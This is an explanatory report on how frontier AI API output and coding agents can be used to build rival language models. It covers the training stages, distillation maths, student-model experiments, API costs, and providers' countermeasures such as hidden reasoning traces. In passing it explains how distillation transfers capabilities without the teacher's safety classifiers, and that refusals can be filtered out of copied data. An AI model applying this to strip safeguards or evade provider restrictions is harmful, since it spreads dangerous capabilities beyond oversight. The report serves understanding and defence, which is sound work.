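# Using a frontier AI model to build a competing model, and how providers try to prevent it

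## How a language model is built, and what a customer can take from one

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These pieces are called tokens, and an English token averages about three quarters of a word. The model computes the probabilities using a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

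The companies that build the most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, mostly keep that file to themselves and sell access to the model. Anthropic does this with Claude, OpenAI with GPT and Google with Gemini. A customer's software sends a request through a paid interface called an API (application programming interface). The provider runs the model on its own machines and returns text, and the customer pays by the token. Most customers use the text to answer support tickets or write software, but they can also use it to build a competing language model. How much the text helps with that depends on which parts of model-building it can replace.

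### From web pages to an assistant

Most developers describe their methods in outline at best, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code, intermediate versions and finished weights for the family of models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The largest has 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with a frontier model, but it went through the same broad stages.

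Building a language model starts with data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text written by other models. Anthropic removed duplicates from this data and filtered it with classifiers (separate systems that label text). The Olmo team collected 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and drew from it a training mix of 5.9 trillion, including web pages, academic PDFs and code. The team had to write new software to find duplicates at that scale. Choosing what to keep also takes computing time. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), which describes a family of very small models, reports about 6,800 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for estimating which data helped, compared with 38,600 for the training itself.

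The next stage is pretraining. The model predicts the next token of a real document, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and this repeats across trillions of tokens. This stage uses most of the computing power. Pretraining Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model took about 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them. Two short extra stages followed, one heavy in mathematics and code and one in long documents. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes another open model, reports that pretraining took about 235,000 of the project's 250,000 GPU hours, or 94%, and that all the training cost roughly €500,000.

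The result is a base model, which is odd to talk to because it has not been trained to hold a conversation. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives the same message, "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?", to two versions of one small model. The base version continues the text as if it were a document, while the version that has been through post-training answers the question.

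Post-training has several steps. The Olmo team first trained the base model on examples of good responses, many with the reasoning written out. It then showed the model pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software rewards good attempts. Post-training took about nine of the project's 56 days. Ettinger and colleagues spent much of that time running the same step with different settings and keeping what worked, because there is little theory to guide the choice. In *EngGPT2*, post-training used 4,000 GPU hours, under 2% of the total. The stage that makes a model useful therefore takes little computing power, but it requires good examples and problems, which are scarce and must be written by people or by a model. The Olmo team used models to generate some of its reasoning examples.

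Developers evaluate models throughout development. Training a full-size model for every idea would cost too much, so they train small ones and compare their scores. Because small models often do no better than chance on hard tests, Ettinger and colleagues measured the probability that a small model assigns to the correct answer, which starts to change long before the model can produce that answer. They also used 23,000 scores from 70 other models to work out which tests measure the same thing.

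### What it costs, and where the money goes

At $2 per chip-hour, Olmo's 56 days cost $2.75 million. Ettinger and colleagues compare this with the $5.576 million that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Figures like these exclude staff (the Olmo paper has more than 60 authors) and most of the computing.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates what share of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went to the training runs that produced their released models. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to disclose their finances when they went public, it was 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

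If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower who can learn the answer from the leader avoids most of that spending. Followers can learn from published papers, rumours, close study of how a leading model behaves, training on that model's output, or just the knowledge that a thing is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't. Without MiniMax's Hailuo models, whose training cost is a rough guess, its share falls to about 12% as well. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars.

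### What comes back through the API

A customer of a frontier provider receives text. Some of it may be tool calls, which are structured requests for the customer's software to take an action, such as running a search or editing a file, and report the result.

Recent models also write out a long reasoning trace before they answer, and providers now mostly hide it. OpenAI's guide for developers says that customers pay the output price for these reasoning tokens but cannot see them. Customers can ask for a summary, and they may also get an encrypted copy that their software can send back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for Claude, describes much the same arrangement. A different model writes the summary, recent Claude models leave it out unless the customer asks for it, and no setting returns the original trace.

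The provider keeps the weights, the training data and the training code. At each step the model also computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the customer sees only the token it picked. A copier could learn much more from the complete list of probabilities than from that one token. Providers have only ever released a small part of it. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returned the log probability (the logarithm of the probability) of each token in the answer and of at most five likely alternatives. OpenAI's reasoning models don't offer even this. A thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message returned for such requests, and a user in another, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the change to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning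 model.

### Two routes from a frontier model to a rival

One method is distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model is called the teacher and the other the student. The customer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The customer can also have the teacher write problems for the student to practise on in reinforcement learning. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's provider has forbidden it.

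Distillation mostly supplies material for post-training. The student must already be a working language model, so somebody must have pretrained it, which would take 94% of the chip time if the proportions matched *EngGPT2*'s. Distillation can save a company the scarce parts of the work: the expert examples, the practice problems, and some of the experiments it would otherwise run to find out what good training data looks like.

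The other route is development assistance, in which the customer has the model do engineering work, such as writing the code that filters the data, finding out why a training run crashed, or planning the next experiment. Anthropic says it is most worried about building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing AI chips. The model's answers need not go into the new model's training data. With this route, the model can help with the expensive stages that distillation leaves alone, but it doesn't transfer its abilities directly, because the new model still learns only from its own training data. The customer also still has to obtain the chips.

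The two routes look different to a provider. Anthropic describes distillation as huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, while requests for help with a training pipeline look much like other engineering requests. A project can also use both routes, since a coding agent can write the script that collects a teacher model's answers.

Stealing a model's weights and building on an open-weight model are two other, separate ways to get a strong model. Stolen weights are the model itself, so the thief has no training to do. Providers defend against this theft by securing the weights against intruders, rather than by limiting what the API returns. The weights of an open-weight model are published for anyone to run or retrain. OpenAI has released one called gpt-oss, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to deal with its full reasoning,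 which OpenAI's hosted models withhold. An open-weight release can still leave out much else, including the training data, and Ettinger and colleagues reserve the phrase "fully open" for models released with that data too. An open-weight model can also serve as the student in distillation, which lets the copier skip pretraining.

### What counts as a clone

In this report, a clone is a model built to match another model's abilities closely enough to replace it, without access to the original's weights. How close is close enough depends on the user. A model that equals Claude at programming but is worse at everything else replaces Claude for a software company and for hardly anyone else. Four cases show how the definition applies.

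A firm can train a small, cheap model on the answers of its own large one. This is called distillation, and Anthropic says frontier laboratories do it routinely. The firm holds the weights of both models and needs no one else's permission, so the small model is not a clone, and a ban on cloning would not apply to it.

Suppose an insurer pays to use a provider's model to sort 50,000 emails into complaints and other messages, then trains a small classifier on the labels. This is also distillation, but from another company's model. The classifier can sort the insurer's emails but cannot write a letter or fix a program, so it replaces the provider's model only for sorting. The provider loses the income from future sorting. Whether its contract forbids training such a classifier depends on the wording, but this is far from what a ban on "competing models" is meant to prevent.

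In the central case, a laboratory collects millions of answers across programming, mathematics and conversation, and trains a general assistant on them. The assistant is a clone if it comes close enough to the teacher for customers to switch. The ban is also aimed at attempts that fall short.

The last case is a startup whose engineers use a coding agent to write a pretraining pipeline for a general-purpose model. They do not train on the agent's answers and may not be trying to match any particular model, so the result is a rival but probably not a clone. The ban is still aimed at them. Anthropic states, while explaining its limits on engineering help, that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks its terms. "Competing" therefore covers more than "clone" does, including work that many programmers would regard as ordinary use of a coding tool.

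### Why providers object

One worry is commercial. Anthropic says distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. A company that skipped the experiments has less money to earn back, so it can charge less for the resulting model.

The other worry is safety, which Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts first. It says that distilled models approach the frontier but that their makers have released them without matching safeguards, and it names dangers in biology and cybersecurity. Part of the problem is that some safeguards are separate from a model's weights. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but adds extra safeguards, including classifiers that check for dangerous requests. A student model trained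 on Fable's answers does not acquire those classifiers. If the student's maker then publishes its weights, the capabilities spread beyond anyone's control.

The Anthropic document gives a related reason for restricting development assistance, that Claude would speed up other developers of powerful systems who do not necessarily have "commensurate safeguards". It adds that the company is uncertain how severe this risk is. Outsiders have noticed that the same restrictions serve both commercial and safety motives. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that both motives may have contributed to the limits on frontier development, and considers the limits legitimate either way.

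## What a student model learns from a teacher's answers

Distillation started as a way to shrink a model that a company already owned. Large networks made better predictions than small ones but cost too much to run for millions of users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore trained a small network to reproduce a large one's predictions. Their method uses the full list of probabilities that the teacher computes, but an API customer normally gets only the finished text.

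### Full probabilities and sampled text

A language model computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives an example in which a teacher assigns three options probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. At a temperature of 3, these become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. The order stays the same, but the two small numbers are now large enough to influence training.

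The student computes its own probabilities, q, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the two lists:

loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

This equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence is zero only when the student's list matches the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues computed both lists at the same raised temperature and multiplied the loss by T², because the corrections to the weights otherwise shrink as the temperature rises. Where they had the correct answers, they added a smaller term for matching those.

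The small probabilities are useful because they show which things the teacher treats as similar. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image classifier will very rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, and far more rarely for a carrot. They tested the method on handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors, and a small one with ordinary training made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against the missing digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

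Training on text uses the same formula, except that the target is 1 for the token that appears in the text and 0 for all others. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Tanzania is" and the teacher assigns the three probabilities above to "Dodoma" (correct), "Dar" (for Dar es Salaam, the capital until 1974) and "Arusha" (another city), treating each as one token. The student has the right figure for Dodoma but has the other two the wrong way round. At a temperature of 1, a training step moves the student's score for each token in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability:

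| | Dodoma | Dar | Arusha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Student's probability | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Correction from the full probabilities | 0 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Correction when the teacher's text reads "Dodoma" | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The full probabilities correct both mistakes at once, while the sampled word lowers the score for "Dar", which was already too low, and raises the score for "Dodoma", which was already right. These errors average out over many samples of the same prompt. "Dar" appears in 4% of the answers, and its score rises sharply each time, so the average correction is 0 for "Dodoma", +0.03 for "Dar" and −0.03 for "Arusha". A copier can therefore recover the information, but only by paying for many answers. Estimating the 1% for "Arusha" to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 10,000 answers to this one prompt, and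 a training set often has only one answer per prompt.

For this reason, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects newsletter article by one of Olmo 3's developers, describes training on API output as a use of synthetic data. It says that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API. People still commonly use "distillation" in the looser sense, which includes training on API output.

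### Copying ChatGPT's style

The first well-known attempt to train a language model on another model's output was cheap. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and responses written by people, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. It then used these examples to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of data, took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. When five of the authors compared answers without knowing which model had written them, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and its teacher 89.

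Taori and colleagues were surprised by this, and warned that their test was small. They also noticed that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

Other groups soon trained similar models, and Vicuna's developers claimed that theirs had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such copies were that close. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They collected the part that covered a broad range of tasks without using the API, from conversations that users had already posted on a sharing website, in a research dataset and on Discord servers.

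About 70 paid raters compared the best copy with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the copy's answers as equal or better. Benchmark results were very different. On Natural Questions, which tests facts that appear in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before training on the broad set of conversations and 15 after. Training on more conversations did not improve scores on this benchmark or on the others, which covered general knowledge and programming, but using a larger base model did.

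The students had copied ChatGPT's style. Where ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the student with the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT matched the first in using a list 83% of the time, so that student had almost nothing left to learn about when to write one. Its answers were also confident and well organised, and raters without expertise or much time missed the errors in them. Alpaca's five judges may have missed errors in the same way.

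Copying worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, and training on those raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. Matching ChatGPT broadly, they argued, would require either a far larger and more varied collection of its answers or a better base model. The student models also reproduced some of ChatGPT's cautious behavior and produced less toxic text. This slightly weakens the concern that copied models lack safeguards, although someone copying a model could filter refusals out of the training data.

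### A thousand reasoning traces

Two years later, with better base models and better data available, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked in *s1* for the simplest recipe for a model that reasons at length like OpenAI's o1. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, whose API still returned its traces. To cut the set to 1,000, they first removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models (open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba) could already answer. They then sampled from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces.

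They fine-tuned the larger of those two models, which has 32 billion parameters, for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which costs about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The model's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6% and the Gemini teacher scored 60.0%. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the student was about to stop reasoning raised its score to 56.7%.

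These percentages are imprecise because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% and took 394 chip-hours instead of seven, but the test is too small to show whether the extra data helped. Training on a random thousand gave 36.7%. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also reports 36.7% on AIME problems for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the chosen thousand, well short of the original result. Training still probably helped, because the student also improved on two other benchmarks.

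DeepSeek did the same thing with more data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company generated 800,000 examples with its own reasoning model, R1, and fine-tuned six open-weight models on them. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.8% for R1 itself. DeepSeek also trained a base model of the same size without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model scored 47.0%, and training it took much more computing power. At this size, learning from R1's answers worked far better than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek adds that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

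Most later datasets were closer in size to DeepSeek's than to s1's. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) lists collections of 220,000, 1.4 million and 3.2 million examples. A model trained on the largest of these won a prize competition in olympiad mathematics.

### Why traces teach more than answers

A student model can learn more from a teacher's reasoning trace than from its final answer alone. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most ten bits of information. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems, and a student training on a trace is corrected on every token. The steps are also small enough for a weak model to learn. It can learn to go from "9 years" and "12 months in a year" to "108 months", even if it can't go straight from the question to the answer. A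 student that has learned to write out its working also does more computation before it answers.

Several experiments in 2026 compared training a student with and without the teacher's reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested a student on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It solved 0.76% of the problems before training and 3.43% after training on questions and final answers alone. When the training included reasoning text from Gemini, Claude or GPT, it solved between 52% and 55%. Commercial models now return summaries of their reasoning instead of the full text, but Allouah and colleagues found that students still learned from the summaries.

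*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already been through post-training, on a larger Qwen model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The student scored 67.8% on competition mathematics when it trained on the teacher's worked solutions, and 31.4% when it trained on only the final answers. Some of that gap may be because training on bare answers made the student worse than it was before, by teaching it to skip the working. On programming, removing the explanations made no difference. A finished program already contains most of the reasoning behind it, so a provider that hides its model's reasoning traces still reveals a lot to anyone who wants to copy the model's coding ability.

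The same holds for agents, the models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student that learned to operate websites from records of a teacher doing so. The student completed 41.5% of test tasks when the records included the teacher's reasoning and 33.6% when they did not. Partial reasoning was worse than none. With each piece of reasoning cut off at 500 characters, the student completed 31.0% of the tasks, and at 250 characters, 26.8%. The paper suggests this happened because the student learned to stop mid-thought.

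Whether the traces are correct also matters surprisingly little. Only 53.6% of the thousand solutions in s1 were correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. Their student seems to have learned to try an approach, check it, and go back if it fails. Similarly, Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that students learned ChatGPT's style but few of its facts. Unlike stylistic habits such as writing lists, which don't help a model get facts right, checking its own work does help it with mathematics.

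### What the student must already have

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a thousand examples were enough because the Qwen model had already learned to reason from the many examples of reasoning in its trillions of tokens of pretraining data, and fine-tuning only activated that ability. The model already scored 84% on a standard set of competition problems before it was trained on any traces.

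If they are right, a weaker student should learn less from the same thousand examples, and *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* shows that it does. After this training, Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters each scored 6.7% on AIME problems. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 10%, the 14-billion one 23.3% and the 32-billion one 36.7%. More data can partly make up for a student's small size. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which trained on 800,000 examples, scored 40% in the same evaluation.

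But that student was strong mainly at mathematics. By DeepSeek's own figures, it scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME against 9.3% for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, it scored 33.8% against GPT-4o's 49.9%. In programming, it was behind on one test and ahead on another. The s1 model also beat o1-preview on the AIME but scored lower on GPQA Diamond, 57% against 73%. A few hundred thousand traces don't contain much chemistry or biology, so a student has to learn the facts it needs for those subjects in pretraining.

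### Using a teacher in pretraining

A teacher can also help with pretraining, most simply by judging which documents are worth keeping. A large model scores a sample of web pages for educational quality, and a small, cheap classifier learns to predict those scores for all the rest. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, measured how much this matters. They trained identical models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Pages with high scores led to an average of 11.82 on twelve benchmarks, and pages with low scores led to 8.83. (The models are small and their training was short, so all the scores are low.)

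A teacher can also rewrite web pages for the student to learn from. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes several methods. WRAP rephrases web text in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, while REWIRE rewrites poor documents that a filter would otherwise discard. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC applied the idea to two trillion tokens. Developers do this partly because they are running out of good web text and can get more out of each page by rewriting it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports on a very small model with only 200 million tokens of real text to learn from. Two ways of joining or extending the rewrites into long documents improved its average benchmark accuracy by 6% and 9% over training on the real text alone.

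Niklaus and colleagues compared the methods under equal conditions, with half of each training set rewritten and half original. The best collection of ordinary web text they tested scored 13.77. Pages rewritten as mathematical word problems with worked solutions scored 15.31, and pages rewritten as tables with a question scored 14.83. Plainer rewrites, such as paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia, did worse than the web text. Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like material written by a model, also did worse, scoring 10.33.

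They also varied the model that did the rewriting. A model with 1 billion parameters produced the data that scored 15.31, while a model from the same family with 27 billion parameters produced data that scored 14.76. Results were similar for larger students. For one with 6.2 billion parameters, data from the best rewriting model beat data from the 1-billion one by just 0.21 points. One elaborate prompt did work better with a 4-billion-parameter model, and REWIRE's developers had claimed that large models were necessary. The comparison included no frontier model, so one might still write better problems from scratch. For rewriting, though, a small open-weight model that anyone can run seems to be enough, without paying a frontier provider. Niklaus and colleagues used the approach to make FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens.

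### When a teacher beats ordinary training

A company that owns the teacher can go further and use its full probabilities throughout pretraining. Google has done this for some of its Gemma and Gemini models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when it pays. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on ordinary text, meaning how badly it predicts the next token. Without a teacher, the loss follows a known pattern:

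L = E + (A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ)ᵞ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the results. Adding parameters or data always lowers the loss, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The formula for a distilled student replaces E with the teacher's loss and adds a term for the student's failure to match the teacher. That term also shrinks as the student grows and trains on more tokens.

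Distillation has a limited advantage. With a modest number of tokens, a student learns faster from a teacher than from plain text. Given enough tokens, ordinary training overtakes distillation, though larger students need more tokens to reach that point. If the developer must also train the teacher and will use it only once, ordinary training is always the better use of computing power. A better teacher can even produce a worse student, because a small model can't match the predictions of a much stronger one. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap.

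A company that copies a rival's model avoids the cost of training the teacher, but these results assume that the student has the teacher's full probabilities. Text from an API gives only one sampled token at a time, as web text does. API output is therefore worth buying for pretraining only if it is enough better than web text to justify the price.

### The price of a trillion tokens

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A trillion output tokens would therefore cost $50 million. The table applies the output price to datasets of different sizes. The makers of those datasets used other models and paid much less.

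| Dataset | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, if each had 10,000 tokens | 8 billion | $400,000 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples | 20 billion | $1 million |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | $24.3 million |
| Nemotron-CC's rewritten text | 2 trillion | $100 million |
| Olmo 3's pretraining mix | 5.9 trillion | $295 million |

The real bill could be higher. Rewriting two trillion tokens means sending the originals as well, which adds about $20 million if they are the same length, and the provider also charges for the model's hidden reasoning. A model would have to be about a hundred times cheaper for Olmo 3's pretraining text to cost as little as the Allen Institute's whole training run, which cost $2.75 million. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is not unusually large. Busbridge and colleagues write that even small models need many trillions of tokens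 to become reasonably capable.

Post-training is affordable by comparison. A thousand traces of 10,000 tokens each would cost $500, and a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's would cost a company $1 million, far less than paying experts to write it. Interconnects estimates that two Chinese companies obtained far more data than that from Claude, 150 to 400 billion tokens in more than 16 million exchanges, which would cost $7.5 million to $20 million at Fable's price. It says this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but doubts that it was crucial, partly because a teacher's output can unpredictably make a student worse.

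Reinforcement learning limits what a teacher can supply, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. The teacher can still write the problems and grade the attempts. Grading a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $100,000 in input tokens, plus a little for the output tokens in the grades.

API output can therefore supply the data for nearly all of fine-tuning and part of reinforcement learning. It could also supply a short, specialised stage at the end of pretraining, at $5 million per hundred billion tokens. For the bulk of pretraining, text from a frontier model costs too much, and a small open-weight model can do most of the rewriting. The frontier model is worth paying for at that stage mainly for engineering work.

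## AI agents set to train language models

A coding agent is a language model that works through a harness, a program that lets it run commands, edit files and read the results until a task is finished. Anthropic sells a harness called Claude Code, and OpenAI sells one called Codex. A customer who wants engineering help with a rival model would probably use a coding agent, and in 2026 several research groups measured how much of that work agents can do.

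*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. The researchers paired seven models with the two harnesses to make 11 agents. Three used models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and eight used open-weight models from Chinese companies. The test did not include Claude Fable, which is stronger but comes with limits on this kind of help. Each agent worked alone on six tasks, starting from minimal code and without internet access. The researchers compared what it built with established software or a published recipe on the same chips.

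| Task and measure | Reference | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Best open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch (perplexity, lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.33 | 13.60 |
| Prepare a small model for reinforcement learning (accuracy afterwards) | 17.5% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 15.5% |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning (tasks solved) | 53.9% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 44.2% |
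| Write software to run a large model (simulated income per chip-hour) | $8.18 | $11.52 | $9.70 | $0.75 |
| Write a coding harness (score) | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.309 | 0.421 |
| Share 16 chips among 28 models (score) | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.392 | 0.469 |

Zhou and colleagues scored each agent by dividing its score on each task by the reference score and averaging the six ratios. They inverted the ratio for perplexity and counted a failed task as zero. An agent that equals the references on average scores 1. Opus 5.5 scored 1.25, GPT-6.1 Sol 0.97 and the older Opus 5 0.80, while the eight open-weight agents averaged 0.53. Much of Opus 5.5's lead came from the second task, without which it would score 1.14, and it won the harness task by fixing one extra bug. It still matched or beat the reference on all six tasks, for $425 in API charges.

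### A language model in 12 hours

The first task is the closest to what a rival needs. Each agent received 8 million web documents, a basic training script, four of Nvidia's GB300 chips and 12 hours. It could choose the model's size and design, the training method and how to use the chips. The score was the finished model's perplexity on 4,007 documents that the agent never saw:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

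Here n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A perplexity of 13 means the model was, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. The expression inside the exponential is the pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls the loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be.

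Opus 5.5 reached 12.77, compared with 14.17 for the reference, and its API charges were $44.70. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 13.33 with charges of $5.07. Of the eight open-weight agents, one beat the reference, six did worse, and one never saved its model.

The reference was a 1.5-billion-parameter Olmo model, trained for the same 12 hours by its published recipe. Opus 5.5 beat it with half as much computation. It picked a smaller model, trained it on fewer tokens with a newer method for adjusting the weights, and shrank the adjustments gradually over the last 40% of the run. In the reference run they shrank only over the last 1.3%, which suggests that the recipe suited a much longer run. A specialist planning a 12-hour run would probably have changed the same setting. So an agent can improve a good recipe for the hardware and time available, but this test didn't compare it with an expert doing the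 same.

### The steps of a pretraining project

Singularity-Bench did not include collecting and cleaning raw text, the first step of a real project. This is a large omission, because much of the progress in pretraining has come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

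The second task tested how well agents choose among existing datasets. Each agent had 12 hours to give a 1-billion-parameter Llama model extra training before a fixed round of reinforcement learning. It could draw on about 700 billion tokens, far more than it had time to use. After reinforcement learning, the model Opus 5.5 prepared answered 31.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 17.5% for a model trained on a published mixture of data and 9.5% for a model with no extra training. Opus 5.5 took 97% of its tokens from datasets of written-out reasoning. In its own trials, it also found that the model was answering programming questions in the wrong format, so it added examples in the right one. Four of the 11 agents left the model worse than if they had done nothing. One cause of failure was teaching the model to imitate long reasoning without teaching it to finish within the length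 limit.

Developers use small trials to help choose a model's architecture. Opus 5.5 did this too, timing the chips before it settled on a size, and still had its main run going after 44 minutes. But small trials can mislead. All the agents chose dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many larger models use a mixture of experts, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. The agents' runs were around 10²⁰ operations, where the choice would hardly matter on those numbers. A team that judged designs only at that size could reject one that it would need for larger runs.

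The training code has to use the chips efficiently. The five best pretraining runs in Singularity-Bench performed 795 to 923 trillion operations per second on each chip, while the runs with simpler code performed 307 to 513. Human-written software did better than any of them. Megatron-LM, the free Nvidia system used for the reference, completed twice as many operations as Opus 5.5's code in the same 12 hours.

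A frontier run also has to be spread over thousands of chips in many machines, but the pretraining task used four chips in one machine. Only the last task in the table used several machines, and there the agents divided them among models that were already trained. Singularity-Bench therefore doesn't show whether an agent can build a system for training across many machines, which is one of the kinds of help Anthropic worries about most.

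The fourth task gave agents 12 hours to write software for running a model with 320 billion parameters, which required kernels, the small programs that run on the chips themselves. Opus 5.5's version earned 41% more than SGLang, a mature open-source system. Its median speed was about the same, but it managed the queue better, so 90% of requests got their first token within 0.48 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for SGLang. Six of the 11 agents earned nothing. A rival needs such fast software for reinforcement learning as well as for serving customers.

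Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a related test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test suits an agent well because the goal and the way to measure success are fixed in advance.

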